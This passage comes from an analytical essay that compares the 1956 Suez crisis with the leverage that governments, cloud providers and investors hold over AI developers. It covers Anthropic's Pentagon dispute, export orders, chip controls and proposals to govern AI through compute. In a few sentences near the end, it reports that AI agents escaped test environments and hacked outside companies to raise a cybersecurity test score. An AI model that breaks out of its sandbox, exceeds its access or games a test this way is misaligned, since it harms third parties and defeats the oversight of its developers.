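Some customers were more nervous. According to Lin's ruling, many defence contractors looked for ways to stop relying on Claude, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. The designation doesn't require that, but a contractor might find it easier than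 proving that nobody had used Claude on a military project.

Anthropic told the California court that the full ban could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. But when the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, it described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

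Anthropic's revenue still grew by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, which suggests that any loss was small compared with its growth. The figures do not show how much faster it might have grown without the dispute, and Lin's order had protected it from the wider ban since March.

Anthropic's backers mostly supported it. Microsoft filed a brief on its side in California, and four technology trade associations did the same in Washington, among them CCIA, whose members include Amazon and Google. A group of OpenAI and Google employees also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in a personal capacity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had their own reasons to help. They were Anthropic's shareholders and resellers, and any of them could be the next supplier to refuse a Pentagon demand.

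Investors were less united. Reuters reported in early March that some were pressing for Anthropic to calm the dispute. That would not necessarily have meant giving up the two limits, and there is no public report that any backer threatened to withhold money or compute if Anthropic kept them.

### Why Anthropic did not give way

The result depends on which threat Anthropic faced. The table applies the five conditions for leverage to the formal designation and to the ban Hegseth announced, assuming he could have enforced it.

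| Condition | Formal designation | Hegseth's wider ban, if enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers control something vital | No | Yes |
| No substitute in time | No | Yes |
| Cheap enough to withhold | Partly | No |
| Clear demand and visible compliance | Mostly | Mostly |
| Supply worth more than the action | No | Probably |

The Pentagon's own contracts were not vital to Anthropic. Its agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year, which was less than 1 per cent of the $14 billion annual rate of revenue it had reported that February. Anthropic could also replace defence customers with others. The quarrel even won it some, as Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend.

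Cutting Anthropic off was harder for the government than Hegseth had suggested. The Pentagon had other suppliers but gave itself six months to remove Claude. By April, news outlets had reported that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity capabilities. The wider ban would have been much more damaging, because it would have brought the Pentagon into conflict with three of its own cloud providers and might have ruined one of America's leading AI companies.

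The demand was clear and had a deadline, but it was less clear that accepting it would have made Anthropic safe. The government told Lin it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have prevented the punishment. That seems too strong, because three days before the deadline Hegseth had offered to spare Anthropic the punishment if it signed. Still, a company has less reason to sign if it expects its customer to distrust it anyway.

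Finally, Anthropic valued the two limits highly. It told the court that dropping them would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Companies often say such things, but Anthropic kept refusing to drop the limits after the president threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences".

The only threat the Pentagon could lawfully carry out was to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic lost very little when it did. The wider ban might have forced Anthropic to yield, but Hegseth needed legal authority to impose it, and Anthropic obtained a court order against it 17 days after suing. In 1956, the United States needed no such authority to refuse to help Britain.

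### The release that Washington did stop

On 12 June, three and a half months after Anthropic refused the Pentagon, the Commerce Department cited national security and ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). This time Anthropic obeyed at once. It turned off both models for everyone, which it said was the only way to be sure of complying.

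The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June after reviewing its national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day. The government had kept two of the most capable models in the world off the market for about 19 days, even for American customers, whom the order did not mention. No cloud provider or investor is known to have done anything similar.

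In this case, as at Suez, a government stopped something already under way. But it used a legal order, which Anthropic could have been prosecuted for ignoring, and did not have to threaten to withhold anything the company needed. Obeying the order also required less compromise of Anthropic's principles than the Pentagon's demand would have, because a cautious developer can pause a release without giving up its limits. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments" through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Members of Congress have since proposed several such processes.

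The June order was a poor example of such a process. Export law governs who receives a technology, so the order singled out foreigners, although an American could misuse a dangerous model just as easily. The government also said little publicly about what worried it or what Anthropic did to satisfy it. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said in September that the company had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side". But the next day Michael announced that the Pentagon still considered Anthropic a supply chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

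### Acting through chip suppliers

A government can also restrict a developer without giving it any orders, by controlling what its suppliers may sell. The United States has done this to Chinese developers since October 2022, when it began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China. It has no jurisdiction over a developer such as DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, but it can stop Nvidia from selling DeepSeek those chips. American export rules can also restrict TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, which stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of them.

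The first version of the rule restricted chips that both were very powerful and could exchange data with one another very quickly. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. In October 2023 the government closed this gap by dropping the test for connection speed and relying mainly on a score for computing power. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, far above the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, does 148 trillion and scores about 2,400, or 15 per cent of the H100's score.

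The policy then changed several times. The government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and agreed that summer to allow them again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has the same score as the H100 and more memory. The Commerce Department began considering H200 licences case by case in January 2026. China's government was discouraging its companies from buying Nvidia's chips, to get them to use Chinese ones.

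The controls have hurt Chinese developers but have not stopped them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chinese companies have coped by stockpiling chips, renting data centres abroad, buying from Huawei and finding ways to train models with less compute. As of December 2026, the best models anyone can download and run are Chinese, but some months behind the strongest American models. Nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls.

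The controls also haven't made Chinese developers more careful about what they release. DeepSeek kept publishing its models for anyone to download. The United States never offered it more chips for holding a model back, so DeepSeek had nothing to gain by doing so.

### Official pressure towards caution

Other officials asked whether Anthropic and OpenAI had been careful enough. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

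The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which lets it pursue a company that misleads customers about its safeguards. It has no general power to approve a model before release, but it could still influence later releases. Anthropic has said that the inquiry might lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

A grudge against Anthropic cannot fully explain the FTC's inquiry, because the agency also subpoenaed OpenAI, which had signed an agreement with the Pentagon. After the events of February, the inquiry might look like an example of the political retaliation that Anthropic warned investors about in its prospectus.

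The European Commission has stronger powers over releases. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the European Union, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so the largest fine would be about $2 billion, ten times the full value of its Pentagon agreement.

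On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked into other systems. Some lawyers argue that the EU's law exempts research, including such tests. If they are right, the Commission could act against models the companies sell in Europe but might have no power over the tests.

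## Where does the comparison between Britain and an AI developer break down?

Britain's leaders went to war at Suez partly because they compared Nasser with the dictators of the 1930s. The day after Nasser nationalised the canal company, Macmillan called him "an Asiatic Mussolini" in his diary, according to History News Network's *Sixty Years After the Suez Crisis, It's Time to Correct Misconceptions*. In a letter reprinted in Spartacus Educational's *Suez Crisis*, Eden told Eisenhower that he had never thought Nasser a Hitler but that the parallel with Mussolini was close. That autumn, Eden added in *Message From Prime Minister Eden to President Eisenhower* that Nasser was in Russian hands, as Mussolini had been in Hitler's, and that weakness would only bring Nasser and Russia closer together.

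Eden saw the seizure of the canal as another Rhineland, according to The Conversation. Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, nobody stopped him, and he went on to take Austria and Czechoslovakia. If the comparison was right, waiting was more dangerous than fighting. Eisenhower agreed with Eden about what Nasser wanted but not about what would happen next. In a September letter quoted by History Learning Site, he called Eden's forecast "a picture too dark" and expected Arabs to rally to Nasser if the West used force too soon.

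Gaitskell, the leader of the opposition, made the same comparison but drew a different conclusion. On 2 August he told the Commons that Nasser's behaviour was just what Britain had met from Mussolini and Hitler (Hansard, 1956), but he also said in that speech that it would be difficult to find any legal justification for using force. The analogy persuaded both men that Nasser was dangerous, but it did not settle what Britain should do.

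Ministers also had a closer precedent. In 1951 Iran nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, which ran a huge refinery at Abadan, and Britain failed to reverse the decision, partly because the United States would not support it. Gill Bennett, a former chief historian of the Foreign Office, writes in Engelsberg Ideas' *The pitfalls of hindsight* that neither Eden nor Macmillan seems to have considered Abadan during the crisis. That precedent would have led them to ask what the United States would do, which they misjudged. Bennett also complains that British politicians now use "Suez" itself as a lazy comparison.

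### How to test an analogy

Khong, in *Analogies at War*, used interviews and declassified documents to study how American leaders decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. He argues that leaders use analogies to think, and not only to justify decisions they have already made. Analogies help them judge quickly what sort of problem they face, how much is at stake and which response is likely to work. Macmillan's diary fits this argument, since he had nobody to persuade there. Khong also uses psychology to explain why leaders often choose analogies badly. They pick events that come easily to mind, match them to the present on superficial features, and keep the analogy despite contrary evidence.

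The likeness between Britain's position at Suez and an AI company's is partly superficial, even though Suez comes easily to mind. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught the uses of history to officials at Harvard, proposed a way to check such likenesses in *Thinking in Time* (1986). The Field Grade Leader's *Thinking in Time*, a summary for military planners, sets out the steps. Planners first separate what is known about the present from what is unclear and what is presumed. They then list the likenesses and differences between past and present, and only afterwards ask what to do.

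Applied to AI developers, the first step gives roughly this:

- **Known:** Anthropic has about $895.4 billion of compute and other commitments, and SpaceX will soon be able to leave on 90 days' notice.
- **Unclear:** Outsiders cannot tell what most cloud contracts let a provider do if it objects to a model, or whether any provider has privately threatened a developer.
- **Presumed:** A developer will one day want to release a model that its backers consider too dangerous, and the backers will try to stop it.

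The presumption is the weakest part, since the best-documented disputes so far ran the other way.

A list of differences can also mislead. In 1965 Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, wrote a memo comparing America's position in Vietnam with that of France in 1954. He found many differences and almost no similarities. France had half a million troops in a major war, for example, and an unstable government at home. As the New York Review of Books review of *Thinking in Time* explains, Bundy would have learned more by comparing America with France in 1950 or 1951, before France had committed so many troops. He could also have asked what America might look like in 1968 if the war dragged on.

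Comparing Britain in November 1956 with Anthropic in November 2026 could mislead, because Britain was close to running out of usable reserves and Anthropic had just completed its share sale. But Anthropic's cash, an estimated $249 billion, covers only about 28 per cent of its commitments, and the rest has to come from future customers and investors. It would be fairer to compare Britain with a hypothetical Anthropic after two years of disappointing growth.

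A long list of differences is not enough to refute an analogy. USIP's *The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today's U.S.-China Rivalry* quotes the historian David Hackett Fischer, who called a "perfect analogy" a contradiction in terms. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and concluded that such comparisons can supply useful concepts and warnings even where the technologies differ greatly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on the history of oil and tobacco companies, which misrepresented important data, but denies that AI companies must have the same motives. A difference between Britain and an AI developer matters here if it changes one of the conditions that gave the United States leverage over Britain.

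Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison between Britain in 1956 and an AI developer, although a newsletter or blog may contain one. Writers on AI have used Suez as a metaphor for a physical bottleneck. Rashid, in *Why the AI economy can't rely on a single digital Suez*, warns that more than 90 per cent of data traffic between Europe and Asia passes through cables in the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea. He runs a company that sells a land route through Iraq, so he stands to gain from the warning. The danger he describes also differs from the one Britain faced, because a cut cable harms everyone who uses it, whereas the United States could release or withhold dollars depending on what Britain did.

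### Growth, shares and contracts

The most obvious difference is that Britain was losing power while the leading AI developers are growing quickly. But Britain's long decline, which Peden thinks Suez merely confirmed, did not cause the run on the pound. Britain ran short of dollars in 1956 despite a current account surplus, and a growing company can also run short of cash if its bills come due before its income arrives.

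Growth makes it easier to raise money, which gives any one investor less power over a developer, but it also means the developer needs more compute every few months. In Lauricella's interview *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, says that if a new data centre is late, Anthropic has to limit usage, turn away new customers for a while, or buy more expensive compute elsewhere. A supplier can therefore hurt Anthropic just by being slow to provide more. This is quite similar to 1956, when American officials did most of their damage by waiting.

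A supplier that owns shares in a developer is less likely to cut it off completely. If Amazon shut off Anthropic's compute and the value of its stake fell by half, Amazon would lose about $119 billion, more than Anthropic's $110 billion commitment to it. The United States also had something to lose in 1956, since Humphrey worried about what would happen if the pound collapsed. But he ended that danger within a day by approving a loan. Amazon would find it harder to win back customers who had left Anthropic during a shutdown.

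Contracts are a bigger difference. The United States had never promised Britain dollars for an invasion of Egypt, so it broke no agreement by refusing them. Most of Anthropic's suppliers have signed multi-year agreements. In this respect Anthropic resembles France, which had arranged its IMF credit before the fighting began. But a contract gives limited protection, because courts seldom order a supplier that breaks one to keep supplying. They usually award damages instead, which could arrive years after the developer needed the chips.

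Competition among suppliers also reduces each one's power over a developer, because a cloud provider that refused to host a model could lose the business to another. This competition protects a developer less during a general chip shortage, and hardly at all against a government that can give orders to every supplier.

### When the supplier is also a rival

Washington wanted Britain to leave Egypt and then recover, because it needed a strong ally against the Soviet Union. Once British troops were leaving, it gave Britain more help than Macmillan had asked for. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft compete with Anthropic, so each could gain some customers if Anthropic faltered. Nvidia is reportedly developing open models of its own, and Rolfes points out that it can afford to offer them cheaply because it makes its money from chips.

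The contrast with 1956 is imperfect, because the United States took over much of Britain's role in the Middle East. In January 1957 Eisenhower offered American money and military help to countries there threatened by communism. Engelsberg Ideas treats this larger role as the American interest that Britain's collapse served. Still, Humphrey's rescue of the pound would be hard to explain if Washington had wanted Britain to fail.

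Rivalry makes a supplier more willing to withhold compute, because it loses less by doing so. It also makes the threat less effective at changing a developer's behaviour, because the developer may expect to be cut off even if it complies. In the earlier example, the target gave up an action worth 10 because refusing would have added an expected loss of 14. It saw an 80 per cent chance of a cut-off if it refused and a 10 per cent chance if it complied. If the supplier is a rival, the target might put the chance of a cut-off after complying at 50 per cent. The added expected loss from refusing then falls to 0.3 × 0.5 × 40, or 6. This is less than the 10 it would give up by complying, so the target refuses, even though the supplier could hurt it just as much as before.

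The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that countries that expect many future conflicts resist each other's demands, because giving way now would weaken them next time. He argued that allies worry less about this and so concede more readily. Britain could give way to the United States in December 1956 and expect to be on good terms again by spring. If Google demanded that Anthropic hold back a model, Anthropic would have to wonder whether Google was worried about safety or its own sales.

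### A company is not a country

A government can give orders to a developer within its own borders, so looking only at the supplies it could withhold, as one would at Suez, understates its power. Eisenhower could not order British soldiers out of Egypt, but in June 2026 a Commerce Department order was enough to take two of Anthropic's models off the market.

The law also protects companies in ways it does not protect countries. Anthropic could sue in its dispute with the Pentagon, but no court could have ordered Humphrey to support the pound. A government can therefore do more to a company than to an ally if it has a legal basis, but sometimes less if it does not.

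An American ally that relies on American compute may be a closer match for Britain than any company. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and warns that many traditional allies risk being left behind. An ally that ran its public services on models hosted there would depend on a friendly government that could restrict the supply for political reasons. It would be slow to build a replacement and, like Britain, would have nobody it could sue to restore the supply in time.

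### Could an AI developer suffer a run?

In a run, people leave because they expect others to leave. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained bank runs this way in a 1983 paper. A bank lends for years but lets depositors withdraw at any time, so it can't repay everyone at once even if its loans are good. Anyone who expects a rush has a reason to withdraw before the others. Holders of pounds were in a similar position in 1956.

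AI developers have a similar mismatch between long commitments and customers who can leave at short notice. A crisis might develop like this:

1. A large supplier gives notice, or the developer withdraws an important model.
2. Business customers fear that the service will get worse and move some of their work to a competitor.
3. Revenue falls, but the take-or-pay bills stay the same.
4. Lenders doubt that the developer can pay, and stop financing data centres meant for it.
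5. The share price drops, and employees who hold a lot of shares accept offers elsewhere.
6. With less compute and fewer researchers, the developer's next model disappoints and more customers go.

This could ruin a company, but it would mostly not work like a run on a currency. Consider a business that uses Claude to answer its customers' questions. If other businesses leave, it keeps the same service and may get faster answers because there is more spare compute. It can wait and switch later if the models fall behind. By contrast, anyone who held pounds for too long in 1949 saw them lose about 30 per cent of their dollar value overnight.

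Britain had to defend the pound's exchange rate of $2.80, whereas Anthropic has not promised to buy back its shares at a fixed price. If shareholders all rushed to sell, they would be selling to other investors, so Anthropic would lose no cash, though raising more would become harder. The share price could fall a long way, because investors are paying for growth that has not happened yet. Rolfes calculated before the share sale that a value of $2 trillion would be more than ten times Anthropic's projected revenue for 2028.

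The lenders to smaller cloud companies most closely resemble the holders of pounds. These companies borrow heavily to build data centres, and some offer their chips as security. If several lenders refused to renew their loans and sold the chips, chip prices would fall, the remaining loans would look less safe, and other lenders would have reason to do the same. Such a run would hit the cloud companies first. A developer could lose capacity it was counting on, but if it still had cash, it might also be able to buy compute cheaply.

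Employees can also decide what to do by watching each other. When OpenAI's staff signed a letter in November 2023 threatening to leave, each signature made it safer for the next person to sign, and staying at an empty company would have been worse than leaving with everyone else. But this was more like a strike than a run on a currency, because the staff wanted something the board could give them, and they stayed when it reinstated Altman. Traders selling pounds had no such demand, so Britain had to convince them that it would not run out of dollars.

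The comparison with Suez would become much stronger if a developer were in serious financial trouble, because it would then need a rescuer. The obvious candidates would be Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the US government, and any of them could attach conditions to the money, as Humphrey did. Rolfes says that Nvidia already backs large debts for OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips in return. That could give Nvidia some influence in a crisis, even though it has little say over OpenAI's releases now.

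### How often does economic pressure work?

People remember Suez because the pressure succeeded, and anyone who judges economic pressure by its most famous success will overestimate how often it works. Few people bring up Lyndon Johnson's failure to get Britain to send a brigade to Vietnam. People also often remember Suez as quicker and simpler than it was. An essay on Eden and Dulles in The New York Review of Books attributes the success of the pressure to "exactly three days of oil and financial sanctions", although Britain took about four weeks after the ceasefire to agree to leave.

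The best-known study to count failures as well is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg. Its third edition (2007) covers 204 cases since the First World War. It scores each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what the sanctioning side wanted, and on the same scale for how much the sanctions contributed. A case counts as a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more, which requires at least 3 on both.

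| Aim of the sanctions | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| Change of regime | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Stopping a military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Weakening a country's military | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| All | 204 | 70 | 34% |

Suez is one of the four successes against military adventures, and without it the success rate in that group would be 3 in 18, or 17 per cent. Another is American pressure on the Netherlands, also an ally, to end its war in Indonesia in 1949. Sanctions between friends generally worked better than sanctions between enemies, which fits Drezner's argument. This makes Suez a poor guide to pressure between business rivals.

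Even 34 per cent may be too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes among 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He thought that force had decided 18 of the others, and that in eight the target had never given way. He applied a strict standard, counting a case as a success only if no other explanation was at least as plausible. The British ceasefire of 6 November probably would not meet that standard, though the withdrawal is more likely to.

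Such counts may also be too low, because a target that gives in to a private warning is never sanctioned and may not appear on a researcher's list. Drezner found in a 2003 study that economic coercion succeeded more often when it ended at the threat than when the sanctions went ahead. Lists of sanctions therefore tend to overrepresent stubborn targets.

It's hard to know which row of the table applies to an AI developer. A demand to delay a release by two months sounds like a modest change of policy, where about half of the attempts worked. A demand to abandon a company's most valuable product is closer to a major change. Either figure is only a loose guide, because all the attempts were aimed at countries. A cloud provider's private warning to a developer would probably never become public, so nobody can calculate how often such warnings work.

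## Would a more independent developer be a safer one?

A developer that expects to disagree with its backers can prepare, as France did by arranging IMF credit before it fought at Suez. Preparation is expensive, and no single measure protects a developer from every supplier. Preparation also protects a developer's freedom to release a dangerous model as much as its freedom to hold one back.

### Preparing for a dispute

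If a developer rents from several cloud providers, none of them can shut it down alone, but it has to choose between cheap contracts and flexible ones. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in August 2026 to pay Nscale about $45 billion over six years for about 460 megawatts in West Virginia, or about $16 million per megawatt per year. Anthropic pays SpaceX $3.1 billion a month for an estimated 1.1 to 1.6 gigawatts, or between $23 million and $34 million per megawatt per year. Better chips may explain some of the difference, but Anthropic is also paying extra for a short contract, which SpaceX can also end.

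Software that runs on several kinds of chip lets a developer move its work between them, but its engineers have to keep the model behaving the same way on each. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three faults that had made Claude's answers worse for several weeks. One came from a mistake in setting up its Google chips, which made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions. Moving the work also requires that someone has spare chips of the other kind to rent out.

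Anthropic's most ambitious measure is Anthropic Direct, under which it leases chips in data centres dedicated to its own use. Forlini reports that other companies find the land and power and manage the sites. Anthropic's rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years before interest, or about $25 billion a year if the payments are even. The company had taken a step in this direction in November 2025 with a $50 billion plan to develop sites with the British company Fluidstack. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) called the plan Anthropic's first major project of this kind outside its cloud partnerships.

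According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic secures buildings early and waits to commit to chips until it knows what it needs. It plans to use the new sites to replace its expensive short-term compute. Securing buildings early is the closest thing an AI developer has to an IMF stand-by arrangement, because a building with power already connected would shorten the wait if a cloud provider withdrew. Anthropic would still have to find chips, though.

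Anthropic Direct makes Anthropic less dependent on renting from cloud providers, but not less dependent on them for credit. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* describes one such deal, in which investors committed $34.5 billion in loans for Google chips that Anthropic will use. They lend to a separate company that owns the chips, and Anthropic's rent repays them. Broadcom supports $30 billion of the debt, but it has to step in only after a default.

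Broadcom could decline to support the next loan, and Anthropic might then pay more or get less compute. But supporting a loan does not by itself let Broadcom switch off the chips if it dislikes a model. Lenders provided the other $4.5 billion, about 13 per cent of the total, without Broadcom's support, so some are already willing to rely on Anthropic alone.

A developer can also arrange credit, but banks often attach conditions that let them refuse to lend when the borrower is in trouble. In May 2025 Anthropic arranged a $2.5 billion credit line, which would cover about 23 days of compute at the rate it was spending in the third quarter of 2026. The cash from its share sale is a much better defence, since no bank can withdraw it.

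A developer with many customers can afford to refuse one of them, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. It may also have to refuse whole groups. Cape Fear Advisors report Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy provided 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. On revenue of about $33.2 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Anthropic could lose that much and still grow. But having many customers protects a developer less if they all prefer a competitor's new model, and Anthropic reaches some of its customers through the same three cloud providers it might be in dispute with.

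### Independence for the cautious and the reckless

Whether a developer's independence makes the public safer depends on its backers as well as on the developer. Independence helps if the developer would hold back a dangerous model that its backers want released, but it does harm if the developer would release a dangerous model that its backers would have stopped.

Suppose a developer has trained a dangerous model. Let *d* be the probability that it would release the model if left alone, and *h* the probability that its backers would halt that release. Let *f* be the probability that they would force a release if the developer wanted to hold the model back. Dependence makes a release less likely if:

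*d* × *h* > (1 − *d*) × *f*

Dependence on backers could make a cautious developer slightly more dangerous and a reckless one much safer. For example, backers might stop 30 per cent of a developer's dangerous releases and force it to release 5 per cent of the dangerous models it held back. A cautious developer acting alone might release 10 of 100 dangerous models. Its backers would stop 3 of those releases but force it to release 4.5 of the other 90, for a total of 11.5. A reckless developer acting alone might release 60. The same backers would stop 18 and force it to release 2 of the other 40, for a total of 44.

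These numbers are invented, but the real ones can be roughly judged from the public record. Nobody has reported a cloud provider or investor stopping a major release because of its dangers, so *h* looks close to zero. Microsoft released its Bing chatbot after OpenAI had advised it to wait, so *f* is probably higher. If these cases are typical, dependence does little to restrain reckless developers and puts some pressure on cautious ones to release. On this evidence, more independence would be slightly safer, unless somebody gave backers a reason to stop dangerous releases.

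A developer that was independent of its backers would still face competition. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to move staff into security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model (one that surpasses the best so far) to help improve later ones, while Amodei was recommending a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

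The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, presents the shorter wait as a sign that investors are pressing Anthropic to keep up in the AI race. Competition is a more convincing explanation than investor pressure, because Anthropic's outside shareholders have little power to outvote its founders. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

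Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by continuing at full speed whatever the others do, even if they would all prefer that everyone slowed down. A developer with its own data centres and unlimited cash would still have this problem.

### Could cloud providers be given the job?

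Some researchers have proposed that governments use AI developers' dependence on chips to regulate them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues argued that governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms. Large amounts of compute are hard to hide and easy to count, suppliers can withhold it, and only a few companies make the best chips. Governments could therefore use compute to see who is building powerful AI, influence who gets to build it, and enforce rules.

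The next month, Heim and another group of colleagues worked out in *Governing Through the Cloud* what this would mean for cloud providers. A provider would protect its customers' models from theft, keep records of its largest customers, check what they were doing, and act against those who broke the rules, possibly by cutting off their compute. The paper argued that much of the checking could use information providers already collect, such as billing records, without reading a customer's data.

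A cloud provider could indeed learn a lot from a customer's bill. The July 2026 version of one proposed American law covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Reaching 10²⁶ would take about 29,000 such chips running for 100 days. At $2 an hour per chip, the customer would owe about $140 million, a sum no cloud provider would overlook.

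A customer could make the pattern harder to see by dividing its work among several providers, as developers also do to protect themselves from any one provider. The providers would then have to report to a common register to detect it. They would also struggle to tell training from other heavy use, and the total computing used in one training run doesn't show what the developer does with the model afterwards.

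American policy has applied the idea mainly to foreign customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those training large models. A year later, before the department had finalised the rule, Donald Trump revoked one of the orders behind it. In May 2025 the department warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training a model for weapons or military intelligence. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to let the department control remote access to chips as well as their export.

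Lawmakers have been less willing to make cloud providers check American developers. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who might be training the biggest models, and to be able to shut down the computing resources those customers used. The governor vetoed it, and its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 without those requirements. The European Union's AI Act also applies its rules for general-purpose models to the companies that provide the models, not to their cloud hosts.

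One objection is that Google, Amazon and Microsoft compete with the developers they would be checking. If Google could hold back Claude on safety grounds, it might gain some of Claude's customers, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether its concern was sincere. *Governing Through the Cloud* partly answers this by treating the provider as an intermediary. The government would write the rules, and the provider would report certain facts and carry out instructions.

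That would remove most of the provider's discretion, but the provider might still learn about a competitor's plans from the checks. Google trains Gemini in its own data centres, so it would be checking itself. A law would have to regulate Google directly, and if it can do that, it can regulate Anthropic directly too.

Critics also worry about concentrating power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that limits on who can build powerful AI are hard to enforce and leave it in fewer hands, which makes society less able to cope when something goes wrong. Sastry and colleagues had themselves warned of a similar danger, and recommended exempting small users and reviewing the rules regularly. Defenders can reply that cloud providers are already able to cut off customers, as Amazon did with Parler, and that a law could restrict how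 they use this power. That is a fair reply, but smaller hosts such as Lambda would find the checks harder to afford than Amazon would, and developers might have fewer hosts to choose from.

A developer that loses its compute also needs a way to appeal, and Parler sued without getting its account back. Sastry and colleagues called for procedural safeguards, and a law could provide them by requiring a written order with reasons, a quick review, and action against the disputed model instead of the whole account. But Anthropic needed 17 days to get its first court order against the Pentagon's measures, nearly as long as the Commerce Department kept Anthropic's models off the market in June. Even a fast appeal might come too late to undo the commercial damage, although delaying a cutoff until the appeal is decided might leave a dangerous model running.

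Each of these replies makes the proposal more acceptable by giving the provider less to decide. Together, they leave the provider to keep records and follow orders, and the government to judge which models are too dangerous.

Some people who still want to control compute would leave it entirely to governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Aaron Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. That would remove the conflict of interest but require far more inspection than watching a few very large customers.

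### What the developers have asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios, Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

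SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei, and the total later passed 1,300. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to have ready in case a slowdown became necessary.

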